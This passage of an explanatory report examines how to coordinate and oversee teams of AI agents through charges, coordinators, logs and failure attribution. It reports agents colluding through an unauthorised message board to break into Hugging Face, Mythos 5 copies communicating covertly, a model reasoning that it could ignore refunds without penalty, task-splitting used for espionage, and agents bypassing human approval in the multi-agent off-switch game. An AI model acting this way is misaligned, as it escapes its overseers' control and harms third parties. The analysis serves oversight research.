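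The models' stated reasons resemble those of the parents in Haifa. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it usually seemed to cite the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 often cited ethics. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. A model that behaves well only to avoid penalties needs someone to set and enforce them. The simulation may exaggerate this tendency, because the models often recognized that no real customers were involved.

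### Learning to follow other agents

Training a model to work under a coordinator can also have side effects. Developers train models as subagents, which carry out tasks from an orchestrator. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another during a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone, but they found a way to communicate and broke into the platform together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning, some of them decided to continue because their peers were doing so.

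These records are good evidence that agents influenced one another, but they do not show that subagent training was the reason. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that read it may have been unusually willing to join in, and their peers' example may mainly have given them an excuse. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse cyberattacks, so agents in ordinary use might have behaved differently.

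Anthropic's agents have also coordinated when they were supposed to work separately. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to communicate with copies in other runs. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, but this is unconfirmed. Comparing versions of a model with and without subagent training would better test OpenAI's explanation.

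If OpenAI is right, the training will be hard to do without, because an orchestrator needs workers that follow its instructions. A developer would have to teach agents to defer to their assigned orchestrator but not to any other agent that messages them. Anderson warns against too little deference, since agents that stick stubbornly to their own task may sabotage rivals or resist human correction.

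### Rewards that pull agents out of their roles

Sharing a reward removes an agent's reason to compete with its teammates, but can also give it a reason to do their jobs. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that agents that shared a reward and lost points for being idle drifted out of their assigned roles.

Suppose one agent writes code and another checks it. The team earns 10 points for each finished piece, and any agent that does nothing for a round loses 1. While the first agent writes a piece, the checker can avoid the penalty by starting a second one, which may earn the team another 10. But then the checker may be busy when the first piece is ready for checking. If the reward counts finished pieces even if they are unchecked, the team may earn more by never checking.

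Dropping the idling penalty would allow the checker to wait, but it would also let agents loaf without consequence. A designer could instead reward only checked work, or a coordinator could prevent the checker from writing code. That restriction would keep the roles fixed even when swapping them would help, such as when the writer is stuck.

Rewarding agents for their individual contributions has a different drawback. If nobody can calculate an agent's difference reward and a grader has to judge its contribution instead, the agent can also gain by looking more useful than it is. Anderson predicts, but has not shown experimentally, that such training would encourage agents to claim credit for others' work and to hide their own so that nobody can copy it. Hiding work would undo much of the benefit of teamwork.

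### Choices and private information

A coordinator that assigns actions takes choices away from the people it serves. On Pigou's roads, suppose again that half the drivers value an hour at $30 and half at $10. A toll gives the narrow road to the first group, who each save half an hour worth $15, or $7.50 a day averaged over all drivers. A rota gives everyone the narrow road every other day, and the average benefit is only $5 a day because half the time saved goes to drivers who value it less. The toll's benefit is larger because it favours those who can afford it, as New York's toll does.

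The rota also doesn't account for emergencies. Someone rushing to hospital can pay a toll, but a barrier would keep them off the narrow road if it wasn't their day. The scheduler could allow exceptions, but drivers would then have to explain why they were in a hurry. If drivers could trade turns instead, they could keep their reasons private, but the rota would then work much like tradable permits.

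How much private information a coordinator needs depends on what it decides. Nagle's switch can give each sender a fair turn without inspecting the contents of any packet. A dispatcher who gives the faster road to whoever needs it most has to know where people are going and why. A toll may be no more private than a rota, because number-plate cameras can record the same trips for either.

With language-model agents, a user who wants privacy may get a worse result, because good coordination can depend on pooling users' information. The single agent in the merge queue did well because it had heard from all four users. In other settings, an agent serving everyone would collect patients' symptoms or a group's dietary needs. Giving each user a separate agent would keep more of this information apart, but only if the agents did not share it, and the teams that did best often had to.

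### Unequal treatment and power

A coordinator can treat people unfairly without making the group's result worse. A dispatcher who sends the same half of Pigou's drivers down the wide road every day achieves the same average trip time as one who rotates them, so an authority that looked only at the average would not notice the unfairness.

Ranking by value can have a similar effect. The lead agents that improved the overnight token budget had instructions not to aim for equal shares. This makes sense for one night, but a researcher whose jobs always rank last might never get to run them. The lead could give extra weight to researchers who got less on earlier nights, though this would somewhat reduce the total value of the work.

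Whoever runs a coordinator can also use it for their own benefit. A dispatcher could give friends the faster road or take bribes for it. A toll gives its owner power too, but on Pigou's roads the free alternative limits that power. If the toll is worth t hours, drivers use the narrow road until x + t = 1, so the revenue per driver is

t · (1 − t),

which is highest when t is 1/2. This happens to be the ideal toll, so even an owner who wanted only money would charge the right amount. An owner of both roads could charge much more, because drivers would have no free route left.

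An orchestrator also has power over how much each worker knows. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the group had Claude break the operation into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude carried out. A worker that could see the whole plan would have had a better chance of recognising it and refusing.

Groups of agents can behave badly even when nobody sets out to misuse them. Shen and co-authors (2026), whose work Anderson cites, found that organisations of AI agents were more effective than individual agents but often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Anderson suggests that contact with the group may make each agent behave worse, or that the group as a whole may act worse than any of its members. Limiting messages between agents could help in the first case, but if the problem is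 that no agent sees the whole task, it would leave each agent knowing even less.

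## How does each fix change the work of oversight?

A group of agents can behave worse than any of its members would alone, so checking the agents one at a time may not be enough. The other checks needed depend on the fix. An internal change mostly requires people to test the agents, while a charge mostly requires them to measure what the agents do. A coordinator puts many decisions and records in one place, which makes them easier to inspect but also means that a missed error does more harm.

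### Ten agents with three owners

Suppose ten agents share a nightly budget of 100 units of computing power. One company owns five of the agents, another owns three, and a third owns two. Each agent needs 15 units to finish all its jobs, so without restraint the budget runs out with one-third of the work undone.

An internal change would limit each agent to 10 units through training or instructions. Overseers then have to read ten sets of instructions and test whether the agents keep to the limit, for example when a job is nearly finished or when other agents exceed it. Agents with the same model and instructions can share most of these tests, but they would also share any flaw the tests missed. Overseers also have to repeat the tests after every update.

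No single owner can do all this. The first company can edit and test its own five agents, but it has to trust what the other companies say about theirs. If the third company removes the limit without telling the others, its two agents use 30 units instead of 20, and the other companies have no right to inspect those agents or change them back.

With a charge, nobody needs to look inside the agents. Suppose each agent uses one unit less for every cent a unit costs. At 5 cents, each uses 10 units and the total is 100. The supplier of the computing power needs an accurate meter, a record of who owns each agent and a way to collect the money. If the second company then updates its three agents so that each would use 20 units if they were free, the total at 5 cents rises to 115. The supplier can see the increase on the meter and bring the total back to 100 by charging 6.5 cents, without knowing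 what changed. But it has to keep adjusting the rate, and it cannot tell from the meter whether the agents are doing anything useful with their units.

A coordinator could give each agent 10 units and cut off any agent that tries to use more. People then have only one program to inspect, but they must choose its rule carefully. Each company's share should be fixed, since equal shares for every agent would reward a company for starting more agents. A coordinator's errors also matter more than a single agent's. If one agent misreads its limit as 15 units, the group goes 5 units over budget, but if the coordinator misreads the 100-unit budget as 150, the group goes 50 units over.

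The charge and the coordinator both work without access to the agents because the supplier controls the computing power. If the companies shared a resource that nobody controlled, they would first have to agree on who runs the meter or assigns the shares.

### Public rules and permanent records

Companies that do not trust one another can check a coordinator if its rules are public and it keeps an append-only log, a record that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or delete old ones. A common method gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry would change every later code, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest code can detect the tampering.

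In the budget example, the log would list each night's budget, every request and every allocation. Any of the three companies could apply the public rule to the logged requests and compare the results with the coordinator's allocations, without seeing another company's instructions. The monitor in the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used public rules and an append-only log, which would help an auditor trace a fine to the rule that justified it. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) describes a similar proposal for agents that trade with one another. The agents would record codes calculated from their outputs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

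A log that nobody has altered can still be false or incomplete. If the coordinator gave one agent extra units and never recorded them, all the codes would still match. To catch this, the companies would have to compare the log with an independent record, such as the supplier's meter readings. A public log also shows competitors what each company's agents request. The companies could publish only the codes and let an auditor read the entries, but they would then have to trust the auditor.

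### Tracing a failure to an agent

Even with good records, working out which agent caused a failure is hard. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures by teams of language-model agents. In each case they looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on this, nearly half an hour per failure, and were at first unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers.

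Zhang and colleagues then gave the same task to language models. A model that read the whole record at once was best at naming the responsible agent, and one that read it step by step was best at finding the exact step, but neither was reliable.

Newer methods do better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a model maps how each agent's work influenced later steps, then follows the links back from the failure while checking them against the record. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also links each step to the earlier ones it relied on, and traces how suspicious steps affected the result.

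| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 methods, GPT-4o | Both kinds of team, averaged | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Opus 5 reading the plain record | Automatically assembled teams | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Opus 5 | Automatically assembled teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Opus 5 | One hand-built team | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | Both kinds of team, combined | 72.3% | 52.7% |

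Much of the progress comes from better models. On the automatically assembled teams, GPT-4o found the right step 13.5 per cent of the time from the plain record, without the task's correct answer. Opus 5 reached 46.4 per cent, and the map added about 9 points. The hand-built team's records are harder partly because they run to as many as 130 steps, compared with at most 10 for the others.

Naming the right agent does not prove that a model understood the failure. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 60 per cent of the hand-built team's failures but the right step in only 7 per cent.

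More complete records also make failures easier to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 220 failures. A model that saw only the agents' outputs identified the right agent in 54 per cent of cases and the right step in 17 per cent. When it also saw what each agent had received and how the team was set up, the figures rose to 66 and 30 per cent. A coordinator's log should therefore include the messages and instructions behind each decision. Rerunning the team from a suspected step raised accuracy in identifying the step to 33 per cent.

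Some higher scores deserve caution. Deng and colleagues' method found the right agent 85.4 per cent of the time and the right step 80.3 per cent of the time on part of the Who&When Pro benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators made each failure by inserting an error into a run that had succeeded. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that this can leave obvious clues. In one of the benchmark's systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped just after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on the answers scored almost perfectly, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without that training did not use this clue, so Deng and colleagues' method may not have relied on it either. Even so, the method's results on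 natural failures are a better guide to how it would perform in practice.

These tools are also of limited use for collective failures, which may have no decisive error. If all ten agents in the budget example use 15 units, cutting any one of them to 10 still leaves a total of 145, which is over budget. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites researchers who argue that looking for one faulty step is often the wrong approach.

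For now, the tools are better suited to guiding repairs than to assigning penalties. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods could identify which agent in the hand-built team made the most decisive errors overall, so a developer would know where to start. But if an authority used Deng and colleagues' method to decide whom to fine, more than a quarter of the fines would go to the wrong agent. A charge on metered use avoids this problem because nobody has to establish who caused the failure.

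### Why approving each agent may not be enough

An owner may not be able to avoid such failures by approving only agents that accept human correction, which researchers call corrigible agents. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that are corrigible on their own can stop being so as a group.

They start from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which Hadfield-Menell and co-authors studied a single agent that can act, ask a person for permission or switch itself off. Asking is useful because the person may stop an action that would do harm. It also has a cost, because the person may stop a good action by mistake. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and β measures how error-prone the person is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent will ask if

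|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

It therefore asks when it is unsure enough about the action and confident enough in the person.

In the example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects that its own campaign would earn 0.48 if run alone and that the other would lose 0.48 if run alone. Both σ² and β are 1, so the limit is 0.5, and either agent would ask the manager if it were the only agent. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would earn alone. The table shows what the first agent expects from each choice.

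| First agent's choice | Second launches | Second asks | Second cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ask | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Cancel | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the second agent cancels its campaign, the first does best to ask the manager for approval. If the second launches, the first does better to launch too, because the manager might reject its campaign if it asked, leaving only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The first agent also does better to launch if the second asks. The second agent's best response to a launch is to launch as well, which it values at 0.10, compared with 0.03 for asking. Both campaigns therefore go ahead without the manager's approval.

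This is an incentive failure, at least by the agents' own estimates. If both asked, they would expect 0.39 and 0.40, but the first could expect slightly more by launching instead. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example closer to miscoordination. Two countries' cyber-defence systems get 6 each if both ask for permission and 3 each if both act without asking, while one that acts alone gets 4. Both asking and both acting are equilibria, so a believable promise to wait might be enough to get both to ask.

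Approving agents separately works if the total value of their actions is the sum of each action's value. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to the value of acting, asking or switching off, so it cannot change which is best. But even a small departure from a simple sum can change an agent's choice. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 from its own campaign, and running both campaigns adds an extra 0.15. If the other campaign is going ahead, the agent expects to add 0.55 by launching its own. That is above the limit of 0.5, so it launches without asking.

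The argument assumes that two agents with one overseer choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and can each override the manager. It also assumes that their beliefs are fixed and that each knows what the other believes. The manager must be fallible, because if the manager always picked the most profitable option, asking would never be worse than launching. The margins in the advertising example are very small, although Agrawal and colleagues report the same problem with many other ways of combining the agents' results. They did not test language models, so it is unclear how often real agents would behave like this.

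Agrawal and colleagues propose rewards that make agents count their effects on one another, or that favour waiting. A coordinator could instead hold the only key to the advertising account, so that neither agent could launch without approval. With either remedy, the owner should test the agents together as well as separately. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a change to one agent affects nine of those pairs.

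### Fewer agents or different rewards?

Larger teams are also harder to measure. In Ray's model, a designer chooses both the number of agents, n, and how much to pay each of them per unit of the team's measured output. The measurement contains random error with variance σ² · G(n), where G(n) rises faster and faster as the team grows. The agents dislike unpredictable pay, so the designer has to compensate them for it, which makes strong rewards expensive when measurement is poor. The best reward is

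b = q / (1 + r · c · σ² · G(n)),

where q is the value of a unit of output, r is how much agents dislike risk and c reflects the cost of their effort.

Suppose q, r and c are all 1 and G(n) is n². If σ² is 0.01, the best team has ten agents and the best reward is 1/2. If σ² then rises to 0.04, a designer who keeps all ten agents has to cut the reward to 1/5, and profit falls from 2.5 to 1. If the designer instead reduces the team to five agents, the best reward stays at 1/2 and profit is 1.25. So when measurement gets worse, the designer does better by shrinking the team than by weakening the rewards.

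The best reward stays exactly the same when measurement gets worse only if G(n) is a multiple of a power of n, such as n², although Ray's summary presents the result as general. With other functions, the best reward still falls, though by less than in a team of fixed size. The model also assumes identical agents and a single designer. But in the budget example, no one company could shrink the whole group, and each would prefer the others to withdraw their agents.

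Ray then adds a supervisor, which may itself be an AI agent, that can put effort into making the measurement more accurate. The supervisor's pay also depends on the team's measured output, so it has a reason to reduce the error. In the model, its effort affects only the measurement's accuracy. A real supervisor paid this way could also gain by overstating the output, so someone would have to check the supervisor too.

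### Who can apply each control?

Australia's AI Safety Institute published a broader guide in August 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute. It distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. The ten agents with three owners could belong to the second group if the companies agree on rules. As more parties are involved, a single organisation can apply fewer of the controls on its own.

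A company may not notice when this happens. If it builds an agent to serve human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now contains an agent the company cannot inspect or edit.

Reid and colleagues offer a range of controls and let each organisation choose among them according to how much harm a failure could do. Some controls change the agents themselves, such as giving each agent an explicit role for each task or training it to ask for clarification. An organisation can easily make these changes to its own agents but cannot make them to anyone else's.

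Other controls work like a coordinator by standardising how agents pass on work. In one of the guide's examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary sentences. The booking agent wrongly assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had been required to fill in a form, the empty boxes for airport and class would have made the booking agent stop and ask. A form also gives people a fixed point at which to check and record the exchange. Reid and colleagues suggest recording both each message and how the agent interpreted it, so investigators can find where a false assumption began.

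Charges need payment systems and reliable identities, both of which Reid and colleagues include among the infrastructure agents may share. They note that dismissal and liability do not deter agents, whose identities may be short-lived. A fine therefore has to reach the person or company responsible for the agent. Otherwise, an owner could avoid it by shutting the agent down and starting another.

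The table compares the work that each fix leaves to people.

| Task | Internal change | Charge | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | Each agent's goals and limits | What to charge for, and the rate | The rule for decisions, and each agent's permissions |
| Observe | How every agent behaves, alone and with others | Each agent's use or conduct, and who owns it | Requests, decisions and any activity that bypasses the coordinator |
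| Verify | Test agents before use and after every update | Check the meter and whether agents respond to the rate | Check the log against the rule and an independent record |
| Correct | Retrain or re-instruct each faulty agent | Adjust the rate and refund mistaken charges | Change the rule, or repair or replace the coordinator |
| Authority needed | Each owner's permission to edit its agents | Power to bill the owners | Control of the shared resource, or the owners' consent |
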